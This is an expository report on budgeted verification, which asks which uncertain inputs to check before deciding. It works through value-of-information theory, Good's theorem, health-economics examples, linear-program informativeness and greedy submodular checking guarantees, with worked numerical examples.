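# Budgeted verification of uncertain data: choosing which inputs to check before a decision

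## The problem and a small example

Budgeted verification is the problem of deciding which pieces of uncertain data to check when there isn't enough money or time to check them all. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a city planning a subway line. The city has rough cost estimates for every stretch of ground the line might cross, but they are too imprecise to identify the cheapest route, and surveying every stretch properly would cost too much. Similarly, a doctor choosing a treatment can order some of the available tests but rarely all of them. Both start with some information about everything that matters, know that part of it may be wrong, and can pay for better information. The theory of how to spend the budget comes from decision theory, statistics and the study of algorithms, and also from game theory when the data come from people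 who have reasons to lie.

An *input* is one uncertain quantity or report that the decision depends on, such as the cost of one stretch of tunnel. A *check* is a measurement of one input that takes money or time and is more reliable than the data already held. A *perfect check* reveals the true value. Real checks can err, but perfect ones are enough to state the problem. The *budget* is the most that the decision maker may spend on checks, in money, time or number of checks. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the decision maker uses the existing data to give to an input's possible true values before any check. In *Adaptive Uncertainty Resolution in Bayesian Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Guha and Munagala (2008) assume that the prior comes from, for example, a model of the measuring instrument or historical records of how far off past readings were.

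### Expected payoff and updating

The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A project that pays 7 or 13 with equal chances has an expected payoff of 10. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected payoff. Someone who dislikes risk can follow the same rule by replacing sums of money with utilities, which measure how much each outcome is worth to that person.

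Bayesian updating revises the probability of each possible value according to how likely the observed result would be if that value were the true one. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives the example of an electronic component that may need adjusting by hand before installation. The prior probability that the component is sound, meaning that it needs no adjustment, is 0.7. A test gives a favorable reading for 70% of sound components and 20% of unsound ones, so the probability of "sound and favorable" is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and that of "unsound and favorable" is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A favorable reading therefore raises the probability that the component is sound to 0.49/0.55, or 0.891. A perfect check makes this calculation unnecessary, because the value it reveals has probability 1.

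### The objective

In words, the decision maker wants the affordable set of checks that leads to the best final choice on average, where the average runs over all the results that the checks might give. In symbols, let the inputs be $X_1, \dots, X_n$, let $c_i$ be the cost of checking input $i$, let $C$ be the budget, and let $u(a, X)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the inputs have the true values $X$. For a set $S$ of inputs, write $X_S$ for the true values of the inputs in it. The problem is then

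$$\max_{S:\ \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le C}\ \mathbb{E}_{X_S}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a, X) \mid X_S\big]\Big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Once the results for $S$ are known, each action has an expected payoff, averaged over whatever remains unchecked. The decision maker takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The outer expectation averages over the possible results of the checks, because the decision maker has to choose the checks before knowing what they will show. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the same sequence as a game of four moves against "chance": the decision maker picks an experiment, chance determines its result, the decision maker acts, and chance determines the true state of the world. They solve it backwards from the last move.

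The decision maker acts after seeing the results for $S$ but before learning more about the other inputs, so the unchecked inputs enter the decision only through their priors. Guha and Munagala illustrate this with jobs waiting for a single machine, though they minimize an objective, whereas the formula above maximizes a payoff. Each job has a weight and an uncertain length, and the aim is to minimize the weighted sum of finishing times. If every length were known, the best order would run the jobs by weight divided by length, highest first. If none were known, the same rule would apply with expected lengths. With a limited number of checks, the scheduler uses true lengths for the checked jobs and expected lengths for the rest.

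The objective is much harder to optimize than to write down. Forty inputs allow more than a trillion sets of checks, and a clever search does not always make the problem manageable. Guha and Munagala point out that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case in reasonable time) even when the errors are independent and the only quantity of interest is the smallest reading. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) uses the same objective to choose among several candidates after acquiring evidence about them. It finds exact optimization intractable in general and instead uses an approximation that acquires evidence step by step.

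### Three projects and one check

A much smaller case shows most of what makes the problem interesting. A decision maker must choose exactly one of three projects. Each project has two equally likely payoffs, and the projects' payoffs are independent.

| Project | Low payoff | High payoff | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| C | −30 | 8 | −11 |

With no checks, the best choice is A, with an expected payoff of 10. A decision maker who could see all three true payoffs would take the largest, which averages 13.125 across the eight equally likely combinations. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the difference, 3.125, the expected value of perfect information. No check or set of checks on these projects can be worth more. Similarly, the *value of a check* is the expected payoff of the best choice made after seeing the result, minus that of the best choice made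 without it.

Suppose the budget covers one perfect check, which costs the same for any project, and the decision maker must choose which project to check. One reason to check A is that it is about to receive the money. C is the natural choice for anyone who wants to check the most uncertain project, because it has by far the widest spread, 38 between its good and bad outcomes, and is the only project that can lose money. B ranks second both as an investment and in spread.

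### A budget, a price or a certain answer

The question above assumes a hard budget, meaning that the decision maker can use up to a fixed amount of resources for checking, and using them does not reduce the payoff. This suits resources already set aside for checking. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives the example of solar-powered sensors, which regain a certain amount of energy each day, enough for a certain number of readings.

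Often, though, the objective is the expected payoff of the final choice minus the total cost of the checks, and the best plan can be to buy none. In the component example, the engineer would install the component as it is after a favorable test result and adjust it after an unfavorable one, so the test affects the decision. But in Raiffa and Schlaifer's figures, the expected utility is 76 with the test, after its cost, and 82 for adjusting the component straight away, so the test is too expensive to be worth buying. Similarly, if a check on one of the three projects cost 4 units of payoff, the decision maker should buy none, because 4 is more than the ceiling of 3.125. With a hard budget of 4 and no other use for the money, the decision maker would have no reason not to buy a check.

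Unlike a hard budget, a price also requires a common unit for payoffs and costs. Raiffa and Schlaifer don't see this as much of a problem. They suggest that the director of a clinic might use the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of a new drug and the cost of testing it further. Still, where nobody can say how many hours of an analyst's time a better decision is worth, it may be more honest to fix the hours and ask how best to use them.

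Economists know the price version as the Pandora's box problem, which Weitzman introduced in 1979. Each of several boxes hides a value drawn from a known distribution, opening box $i$ costs $c_i$, and the searcher keeps one box. In Weitzman's original, the searcher must open a box before taking it, and a simple ranking of the boxes gives the best search. The three projects differ because the decision maker may fund A without checking it. With this option, the simple ranking no longer suffices. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) explains that the right order for opening two boxes can depend on what a third one contained. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (2026) finds that the best next move can depend on earlier results even in very simple cases.

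In the remaining version of the problem, there is no trade-off, and the goal is to settle the answer for certain with the fewest or cheapest checks. This version often uses no probabilities. In the work on it that Guha and Munagala cite, the decision maker knows only a lower and an upper limit for each input and wants the exact result with as few observations as possible. The subway planner would have to choose which stretches to survey to be certain of the best route. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* proves a necessary and sufficient condition for a set of observations to be enough when both the objective and the constraints are linear. *No Price Tags?* (2025) gives the more familiar example of the US Electoral College, where a confident prediction requires effort on the few states still in doubt. The paper itself studies a further complication, that the decision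 maker learns the cost of each check only by paying it.

Being certain of the best choice may not be worth another check. Suppose that checks have shown that project A pays 7 and project B pays 0, while project C could pay as much as 8. Proving which project is best takes a third check, but a decision maker who skips it and takes A gives up at most one unit of payoff. The hard-budget and price versions of the problem take the size of this possible loss into account, while the certainty version requires the third check whether the possible loss is one unit or a thousand.

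### Sampling and labeling

Checking existing data is easy to confuse with two other ways of paying for information. One is random sampling. In another of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, an inspector must accept or reject a lot of 1,000 items and can examine some of them first. The items are interchangeable before the draw, so the inspector decides how many to examine, picks them at random, and judges the rest of the lot from the sample. Inputs to a decision are rarely interchangeable. They have different priors, may cost different amounts to check and, most importantly, affect the decision in different ways, so choosing them at random would ignore most of what the decision maker knows.

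The other is labeling examples to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled cases how to sort new ones. Here too, someone with a limited budget picks which items a person should look at. But a label on one photograph is useful for training only if it helps the classifier sort the millions of other photographs it will see later, whereas a check is useful if it improves the decision at hand. The three projects are independent, so checking one reveals nothing about the other two, but the check may still be well worth making. The terminology can be confusing because Krause and Guestrin use "active labeling" to mean finding out the true values of selected hidden states in a sequence, which is what this report calls checking.

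Inputs can be related. Krause and Guestrin's main example is a building full of temperature sensors, where a reading at one location also gives information about the temperature at others. The objective above already covers this case, because the inner expectation uses all the results to update every input, but the calculations are harder.

### Origins

Krause and Guestrin trace the general problem of selecting observations to Lindley (1956) in statistics and Howard (1966) in decision analysis. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley combined Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication, with a prior to score an experiment by the information it is expected to provide. He applied the score to problems of experimental design where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) instead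 valued an experiment by how much it improved the final choice. Howard's information value theory put a money value on removing the uncertainty about a particular quantity. The framework has changed little since. *The Last Expectation* (2026) builds on Raiffa and Schlaifer and on Howard, and ranks measurement systems by the value of their information minus their cost.

The three projects show how much the two starting points differ. Each payoff has two equally likely values, so a perfect check on any one of them yields exactly one bit of Shannon information. By that measure A, B and C are tied, regardless of the size of their payoffs.

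## When a check can change the decision

Checks on the three projects give equal Shannon information, but they differ in what the decision maker would do after each result. If a check on B shows that B pays 16, the decision maker takes B instead of A and gains 6 over A's expected 10. If it shows that B pays 0, the decision maker still takes A. The gain of 6 comes half the time, so the check is worth 3.

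A check on A is worth less. If A pays 13, the decision maker keeps it. If A pays 7, the decision maker switches to B, whose expected payoff is 8, and gains 1. That also happens half the time, so the check is worth 0.5. A check on C is worth nothing, because even C's good payoff of 8 is below A's average of 10, and the decision maker takes A whatever the check shows. Perfect information about all three projects is worth 3.125, so the check on B alone provides 96% of the possible gain from checking.

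The same reasoning gives a formula for any set of independent projects. Let $m_1$ be the expected payoff of the favorite and $m_2$ that of the runner-up. Checking any other project $i$, with payoff $X_i$, is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(X_i - m_1, 0)]$, the average amount by which its payoff exceeds $m_1$, counting zero when it falls short. Checking C is therefore worth the same whether its bad payoff is −30 or −3,000. Checking the favorite, with payoff $X_1$, is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(m_2 - X_1, 0)]$, the average amount by which its payoff falls below $m_2$, again counting zero otherwise.

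An input is *decision-relevant* if some possible check result would change the best choice. Decision relevance is different from uncertainty, since A is decision-relevant despite being the least uncertain of the three projects, and C is the most uncertain but isn't decision-relevant.

### Why the value is never negative

In symbols, the value of a perfect check on input $i$ is

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,X)\mid X_i]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,X)].$$

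To see that $V_i$ can't be negative, let $a^*$ be the best action before the check. After any result $x$, the decision maker can still take $a^*$, so the best action at that point is at least as good:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,X)\mid X_i = x] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[u(a^*,X)\mid X_i = x].$$

Averaging both sides over the possible results gives the expected payoff with the check on the left and the expected payoff without it, $\mathbb{E}[u(a^*,X)]$, on the right. The difference is the value of the check. It is zero if $a^*$ is still a best action after every result with positive probability, and positive if some such result makes another action strictly better.

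Philosophers call this Good's theorem, after a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s, and that L. J. Savage proved another in 1954. Torsell (2024) adds a forerunner from 1931 in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

The proof rests on assumptions that Skyrms sets out. The check must be free, or its cost must be subtracted from its value. It must not change what it measures, whereas lighting a match to test whether it is dry uses up the match. The decision maker must also expect to update their beliefs correctly and then take the best action.

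The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. In Skyrms's example, a player can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the player to leave the $1,000. A player who follows evidential decision theory would refuse a free look into the opaque box, because after looking, the player would take both boxes whatever was there, and taking both is evidence that the opaque one is empty.

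Finally, the decision maker in the proof acts alone. In a negotiation or a contest, a check can do harm if other people learn of it and change their behavior.

### Variance, entropy and sensitivity analysis

Calculating $V_i$ requires a full model of the decision, so people often rank checks by a simpler measure. The table compares three common substitutes with $V_i$.

| Project | Variance | Entropy | Swing from low to high payoff | Value of a check |
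|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 bit | 6 | 0.5 |
| B | 64 | 1 bit | 16 | 3 |
| C | 361 | 1 bit | 38 | 0 |

Ranking the checks by variance puts the worthless check on C first, but that ranking would be right for a different decision. Suppose the decision maker had to estimate the combined payoff of all three projects and would lose the square of the error. The expected loss from the best estimate would be the variance of the total, 434, and checking C would remove 361 of it. *Value of Information* (2019) treats this kind of estimation and the choice of a medical treatment as cases of one general problem that differ in their sets of possible decisions. Variance also gives the right order for projects that compete with the same favorite if their payoffs follow bell curves with equal means, because a wider curve then means a larger expected gain from switching to that project when a check shows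 it is better.

Entropy depends only on probabilities, so a project with a thousand equally likely payoffs would have about ten bits of entropy even if every payoff were a loss. Nobody choosing among these projects should pay to check that one. Entropy is the right measure when knowledge itself is the goal, as in Lindley's work. If a forecaster's payoff is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true value, a perfect check is worth exactly the entropy it removes. For other decisions, the value of a fact depends on the available actions. *Entropy, Information, and Decision* (1967) gives the example of a used car that may need a valve job. What a man would pay to find out depends on whether he thinks he can buy the car.

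One-way sensitivity analysis moves one input at a time between a low and a high value while the others stay at their expected values. Asking whether the best choice changes works better than measuring how far the payoff moves, which would again put C first. Setting A to 7 or B to 16 makes B the best choice, but neither of C's payoffs changes the best choice. This test correctly identifies the decision-relevant projects, but it ignores probability. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating A by 6 would also pass, though checking it would be worth only 0.006.

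Glynn, Griffin and colleagues (2024), in *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, show how much the rankings can differ in a larger model. Their model compares two breast cancer treatments and has 21 uncertain parameters. Only two of these have a positive value when learned on their own, and both describe how much the new treatment affects local recurrence. The values are 0.36 and 0.19 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health) for each year's UK patients. In the one-way analysis, which raised each parameter by 1%, the baseline rate of recurrence had by far the largest effect, accounting for 46% of the total variation. Learning that rate alone has no value, though it becomes valuable in combination with the other two. Glynn and colleagues still recommend one-way analysis for adapting a model to different social groups, where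 the question is how much the results would change if a parameter differed between groups.

### Single parameters in health economics

Health economists call the value of a perfect check on one or more parameters the *expected value of partial perfect information*. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as the maximum expected benefit from further research on those parameters. It is a maximum because real studies leave some uncertainty. To compare health with money, analysts multiply the QALYs gained by what the health system will pay per QALY, then subtract the extra costs.

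A trial in 64 English general practices tested a package of measures to get more people with type 2 diabetes onto self-management courses. *A model based cost-utility analysis of Embedding referral to structured self-management education* (Pollard, Keetharuth and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the package would add 0.0058 QALYs and £48.19 in lifetime costs per person. At £20,000 per QALY, the health gain is worth about £116, so the package has a net benefit of about £68 per person. The model gave a 73.1% probability that it was worth funding.

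The choice had a 27% chance of being wrong, and removing all uncertainty from the model was worth an estimated £15.25 per person. Among the groups of parameters, the equations that predict damage to small blood vessels over a patient's lifetime had the highest value, £4.50. Knowing the package's effects perfectly had an estimated value of £0.00 per person because, as with project C, resolving the uncertainty would not change the model's recommendation.

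Treatment effects can also be the most valuable thing to learn. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* compares eight ways of treating elderly stroke patients and puts the value of perfect information at €8,959 per person. The eight most valuable groups of parameters were the patients' early outcomes under each treatment, worth up to €3,353 each.

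These figures become useful for planning research once analysts multiply them by the number of people affected. *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in Latin America* (Aceituno et al., 2026) does this for specialist services in Chile. Perfect information was worth about £1,374 per patient, or £44.5 million for all the patients expected over ten years, which is an upper limit on the value of research for this decision. When parameters were varied one at a time, the results were sensitive to four of them, including the probability of relapse after remission, but the specialist service always remained the better choice. The parameters responsible for most of the decision uncertainty included the service's effectiveness in preventing relapses and the cost of treating them.

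### What a linear program needs to know

*Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* shows which measurements together guarantee the best decision, which can't be worked out from the value of a single check. It covers linear programs, in which the decision maker minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. In the subway problem, the weights are the unknown costs $c$ of the stretches, and a solution $x$ records which stretches the route uses. The planner has no prior, only a set $\mathcal{C}$ of possible cost vectors. The planner must choose all the measurements in advance, and each measurement is exact.

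The main idea is that shared costs cancel. If two routes have their first five stretches in common, the planner can compare them without knowing what those stretches cost. In general, comparing solutions $x_1$ and $x_2$ takes only the value of $c^\top(x_1 - x_2)$. The planner can also ignore any solution that isn't the best one for some cost vector in $\mathcal{C}$. The paper calls the remaining solutions *reachable* and writes $\mathcal{X}^\star(\mathcal{C})$ for the set of them. Provided that $\mathcal{C}$ is convex and doesn't include its own boundary, a set of measurements $\mathcal{D}$ is enough to find the best solution if and only if

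$$\operatorname{dir}(\mathcal{X}^\star(\mathcal{C})) \subset \operatorname{dir}(\mathcal{C})^\perp + \operatorname{span}\mathcal{D}.$$

The left side contains all differences between reachable solutions and the combinations of those differences. These are the directions in which the planner needs to know the cost. On the right, $\operatorname{dir}(\mathcal{C})^\perp$ contains the directions in which the planner already knows the cost, and $\operatorname{span}\mathcal{D}$ contains those that the measurements cover. If the right side leaves out a needed direction, two possible cost vectors can produce identical measurements but have different best solutions.

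This leads to a procedure that starts with one reachable solution and searches for another that differs from it in a direction not yet covered by the list. It adds that difference to the list and repeats the search until it finds nothing new. If each measurement reveals one cost, and no exact relationship ties the costs together, the smallest sufficient set consists of every input that appears in at least one of the listed differences. The procedure was tested on a map of a real US neighborhood. When each cost could be up to 7% above or below its estimate, the streets to survey formed a loop consisting of the best route under current estimates and one rival route. At 99%, the planner had to survey every street except those that couldn't affect the choice.

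In the hiring example, an employer wants to hire the best 20 of 100 simulated candidates and must decide in advance whom to interview. The employer knows each candidate's grades and years of experience, which predict the candidate's value with an error of limited size. An interview reveals the value exactly. As the possible error grew over four settings, the number of interviews needed rose from 8 to 24, 31 and 52. Only the candidates in the middle needed interviews. The employer could reject the weakest and hire the strongest without meeting them, because no interview result would have changed either decision.

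Restrictions on hiring can increase the number of interviews, even though they leave fewer options. When the employer could hire at most eight people from each of several experience groups, the numbers of interviews were 8, 28, 43 and 70. A cap creates new close comparisons within a group, including some between candidates who would all have been safe choices without it.

As in any version of the problem that requires certainty, the employer must hold an interview even when skipping it would, at worst, lead to a slightly worse choice.

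### Buying evidence about competing answers

*Best-of-Evidence* tests using the value of a check to decide how to spend a budget. An AI model that can interpret images gave 16 answers to each of about 24,000 questions about medical images from four collections. The simplest way to choose among them is to take the most common answer. The researchers instead broke the answers down into claims, such as the type of scan or the part of the body, and recorded which answers asserted or denied each claim. A program then ran checks before picking an answer, with a budget of 16 units per question. Checking a claim against a fixed vocabulary or the image's metadata used 1 unit, having a larger model judge one claim used 4, and having it judge a whole answer used 8.

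At each step, the program estimated how much each check within the remaining budget would raise the expected score of the top answer, divided this by the check's cost, and ran the check with the highest ratio. Under this rule, a claim shared by all the leading answers isn't worth checking, because the result would raise or lower their scores together, but checking a claim on which they disagree can be very efficient. The paper illustrates this with 64 answers that cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims. Six perfect checks on claims identify the right answer, whereas checking whole answers takes 60 checks for a better than 95% chance of finding it.

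The gains in practice were small. The table gives them in percentage points of accuracy, with 95% intervals.

| Question set | Gain over the most common answer | Gain over random checks |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 0.26 (−0.47 to 0.99) | 1.11 (0.43 to 1.80) |
| PathVQA | 0.43 (0.05 to 0.81) | 0.29 (−0.09 to 0.68) |
| PMC-VQA | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.97) | 0.22 (−0.18 to 0.61) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 0.40 (−0.15 to 0.95) | 0.35 (−0.20 to 0.90) |

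The comparison with random checks matters more here because it comes closer to isolating the effect of choosing checks well. The rule was clearly ahead only on VQA-Med, where random checking did worse than taking the most common answer. Even that comparison was uneven, because the random method could check only claims, while the rule could also request verdicts on whole answers. When the researchers gave both methods the same options on MedXpertQA-MM, the rule's lead shrank to three questions out of 2,000.

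This is weak evidence for the rule, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because the experiment left little room for any rule to succeed. On MedXpertQA-MM, the most common answer was wrong for 1,333 questions, and for 706 of those none of the 16 answers was right. The checks were also poor. On a scale where 0.5 means that a check's result is unrelated to whether an answer is correct, the larger model's verdicts on single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The MedXpertQA-MM results also show a problem with using entropy as a guide, because the checks made the scores much more decisive by an entropy-like measure but hardly changed accuracy.

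### If the priors and payoffs are wrong

All these calculations start from estimated probabilities and payoffs. A decision maker who doubts the data enough to check them has reason to doubt the prior too. Glynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes valid priors and does not easily handle uncertainty about the model's structure.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Let $p$ be the probability that B pays 16, which was 0.5 in the original example. B's expected payoff is $16p$, so A is the favorite when $p$ is below 0.625 and B is the favorite above that. When A is the favorite, a check on B gains 6 with probability $p$, so it is worth $6p$. When B is the favorite, the check gains 10 with probability $1-p$ by avoiding a project that pays 0, so it is worth $10(1-p)$. The same calculation for A gives the following values.

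| Probability that B pays 16 | Value of checking A | Value of checking B | Value of checking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Checking A is worth more than checking C when $p$ is between 0.4375 and 0.8125, and otherwise checking either has zero value. B is the best project to check for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so a decision maker who can check only one project doesn't need a good estimate of $p$. The estimate matters more if the check has a price. If it costs 1 unit of payoff, the check is worth buying only when $p$ is between about 0.17 and 0.9.

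Leaving out a possibility altogether is a more serious error. Suppose C also has a small chance of yielding 100. Checking C then gains 90 whenever C would yield 100, so it is worth more than checking B once the probability of that outcome exceeds one in thirty. A decision maker whose prior gives the outcome no probability will calculate that checking C is worth nothing, and so will leave C unchecked and never discover the error.

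A wrong prior can make even a free check harmful. If the check shows that A pays 7, the decision maker switches to B, expecting 8. But if the true probability that B pays 16 is only 0.25, B pays 4 on average and the switch loses 3 on average. The check on A is then worth −1.5 under the true probabilities. Good's theorem guarantees only that a free check looks worthwhile by the decision maker's own probabilities.

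The diabetes trial shows the same problem. When Pollard and colleagues replaced their main assumptions with effects from the first 12 months of the trial and from earlier literature, the package reduced health on average and usual care became the better choice. The £0.00 value for better data on effectiveness was calculated without these alternative assumptions. The researchers advised against simply adopting the package and recommended testing any similar approach, ideally in a new randomized study.

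One response is to drop probabilities and plan for the worst case, using only the lowest and highest possible payoffs. This does not help rank checks on the three projects, because it gives every check a value of zero. Without a check, the decision maker can guarantee a payoff of 7 by taking A. No check can raise that guarantee, because all three projects may turn out to have their low payoffs.

*Regret* works better. It is the difference between the payoff of the best project in hindsight and the payoff of the one chosen. Without a check, the best the decision maker can do is take A, which limits regret to 9, the shortfall if A pays 7 and B pays 16. Checking B reduces that limit to 1, because if B pays 0, the decision maker takes A, which at worst pays 7 when C would have paid 8. Checking A reduces the limit only to 8, and checking C leaves it at 9. The ranking is the same as before, but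 needs no probabilities. The closing section of *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* proposes a similar relaxation, in which measurements are good enough if they always lead to a decision within some margin of the best. With a margin of 1, checking B alone would be enough.

Regret also has a weakness, because it counts unlikely outcomes as much as likely ones. If C could pay 100, C would become the best project to check, even if the chance of that were one in a million. A compromise is to keep probabilities but allow a range of them, such as $p$ between 0.3 and 0.6. This gives up some of the theory's guarantees. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't hold for such imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing rules for acting on them, so a free check is no longer always worth choosing.

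## Choosing several checks at once

A decision maker who can make several checks can't just pick those with the highest individual values, because the value of a set of checks rarely equals the sum of their separate values. With the three projects, a check on A is worth 0.5 and a check on B is worth 3, but the pair is worth only 3, because checking A can't change the decision once B's payoff is known. If B pays 16, the decision maker chooses B, because A never pays more than 13. If B pays 0, the decision maker chooses A, because even A's low payoff of 7 is better than B's 0 or C's average of −11.

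| Projects checked | Value of the checks |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 3 |
| A and C | 0.5 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A, B and C | 3.125 |

Two checks are *substitutes* if having one makes the other less valuable, as with the checks on A and B, and *complements* if it makes the other more valuable. The check on C adds nothing on its own or to a check on just A or just B, but it adds 0.125 to checks on both, because C is the best project when A pays 7, B pays 0 and C pays 8. So the value a check adds can depend on all the other checks chosen with it. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) applies both terms to information and notes that, even after settling how to measure value, it is unclear how to define diminishing value precisely.

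Complements can matter much more than this. Suppose an action gains 10 if two inputs are both good and loses 10 otherwise, while doing nothing yields 0. Each input is independently good with probability one half. Without a check, the action has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, so the decision maker does nothing. A good result for one input raises the expected payoff only to 0, the same as doing nothing, so either check alone is worth 0. With both results, the decision maker acts only in the one case in four where both inputs are good and gains 10, so the pair is worth 2.5.

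A *greedy rule* repeatedly selects the check with the highest immediate gain per unit of cost. Here each check has an immediate gain of zero, so the rule selects neither. If other checks worth 0.001 each were available, the rule would spend the budget on those first.

### The greedy guarantee

A greedy rule works reasonably well when no check ever gains value from the presence of others. Write $f(S)$ for the value of a set $S$ of checks. The function $f$ is *submodular* if

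$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\ \ge\ f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T.$$

A function that assigns a value to each set of checks is *submodular* if an extra check adds no more value to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. The function is *monotone* if adding a check never lowers the value. Decision value is always monotone, for the same reason that a free check is never harmful, but it isn't always submodular.

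Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if $f$ is monotone and submodular, an empty set has value zero and all checks cost the same, the greedy rule obtains at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible value, or about 63%. The proof is short. Suppose that the budget covers $k$ checks. Let $O$ be the best set, $S_i$ the first $i$ checks that the greedy rule buys, and $g_{i+1}$ the gain from its next purchase. Then

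$$f(O)\ \le\ f(S_i \cup O)\ \le\ f(S_i) + \sum_{o \in O} \big[f(S_i \cup \{o\}) - f(S_i)\big]\ \le\ f(S_i) + k\, g_{i+1}.$$

The first step uses monotonicity and the second uses submodularity. The third holds because $O$ contains at most $k$ checks and none of them adds more than the one the greedy rule picks. Rearranging gives $g_{i+1} \ge (f(O) - f(S_i))/k$, so each check closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best value. After $k$ checks, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best value, which is less than $1/e$. The greedy rule therefore guarantees at least 75% of the best value for two checks and 65% for ten, and the guarantee approaches 63% as $k$ grows.

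The greedy rule can fall short in a corridor with four rooms in a row. A sensor in the wall between two rooms measures both, and the budget covers two sensors. The best plan uses the first and third walls and covers all four rooms. But a sensor in any of the three walls covers two rooms, so a greedy rule might start with the middle wall. The second sensor then adds only one room, for a total of three out of four, which is exactly the 75% that the proof guarantees.

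*A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) notes that $1 - 1/e$ is the best ratio any method can guarantee in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if it can use $f$ only to compute the values of particular sets. In a particular case, though, the greedy result may be much closer to the best. The inequality in the proof can show this, because the best value can't exceed the value of the greedy set plus the $k$ largest gains still available from adding a single check. If those gains are small, the decision maker can stop looking for a better set.

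### Checks with different costs

When costs differ, repeatedly buying the check with the highest gain per unit of cost can fail badly, even without complements. Suppose that the budget is 100, one check costs 1 and adds 2, and another costs 100 and adds 100. The rule buys the first check because its ratio is higher, and then can't afford the second. It ends with a gain of 2 instead of 100. If the budget and the second check's cost and gain grow in proportion, the rule still gains only 2, so its share of the best possible gain can be made arbitrarily small.

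The usual fix is to compare the greedy set with the best single check within the budget and take the better of the two. To see why this works, suppose the greedy rule stops at the first check that would exceed the budget. If it bought that check too, it would get at least 63% of the best value, by the earlier argument applied to each unit of money instead of each purchase. By submodularity, the greedy set and the extra check are worth no more together than the sum of their separate values, so one of them must be worth at least half of 63%, or about 32% of the best value.

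The exact figure is higher. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β⋆≈0.42944* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proves that the repaired rule always obtains at least 42.944% of the best value and that no higher percentage can be guaranteed. Earlier work had already placed the figure between 42.7% and 42.945%, so the practical advice hardly changes.

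The details of the rule matter more. If the check with the highest ratio doesn't fit in the remaining budget, the rule should skip it and continue, because stopping there lowers the guarantee to 35.8%. Dividing the gain by a different power of the cost, such as its square root, removes the guarantee.

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| Highest gain per unit of cost, with no repair | 0% |
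| Stop at the first check that doesn't fit, then compare with the best single check | 35.8% |
| Skip checks that don't fit, then compare with the best single check | 42.9% |
| Try adding the best single extra check at every stage of the greedy rule | 50% |
| Run the greedy rule from every possible starting pair of checks | 63.2% |

The last method restores the guarantee that holds when all checks cost the same, but it needs far more computation. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* proved that starting from pairs of checks is enough to get this guarantee, while earlier work had started from groups of three.

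In the worst cases that Baliga and colleagues constructed, the best set contains two large checks that each cost about 46% of the budget. Many small checks overlap slightly with the large ones and have slightly higher ratios, so the ratio rule picks so many of them that neither large check fits in the remaining budget. This can't happen when every check is small compared with the budget. The ratio rule alone obtains at least 59% of the best value if no check costs more than a tenth of the budget, and at least 53% if none costs more than a quarter.

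### When returns diminish

All these guarantees depend on submodularity, and whether it holds depends on what the checks are for. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2005) score a set of sensors by *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the quantities of interest, such as the temperatures in a building. They prove that information gain is monotone and submodular if the readings are independent given the true temperatures, meaning that the sensors' errors are unrelated.

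The reason is visible in the formula. If $U$ stands for the temperatures and $A$ for a set of readings, the information gain is

$$H(A) - \sum_{Y \in A} H(Y \mid U).$$

The first term is the joint entropy of the readings. It has diminishing returns because a new reading is, on average, less surprising to someone who has already seen more of the others. The second term is the part of that uncertainty due to sensor noise. Since the errors are unrelated, each sensor adds a fixed amount to this term, regardless of which other sensors are chosen. Subtracting it therefore preserves the diminishing returns.

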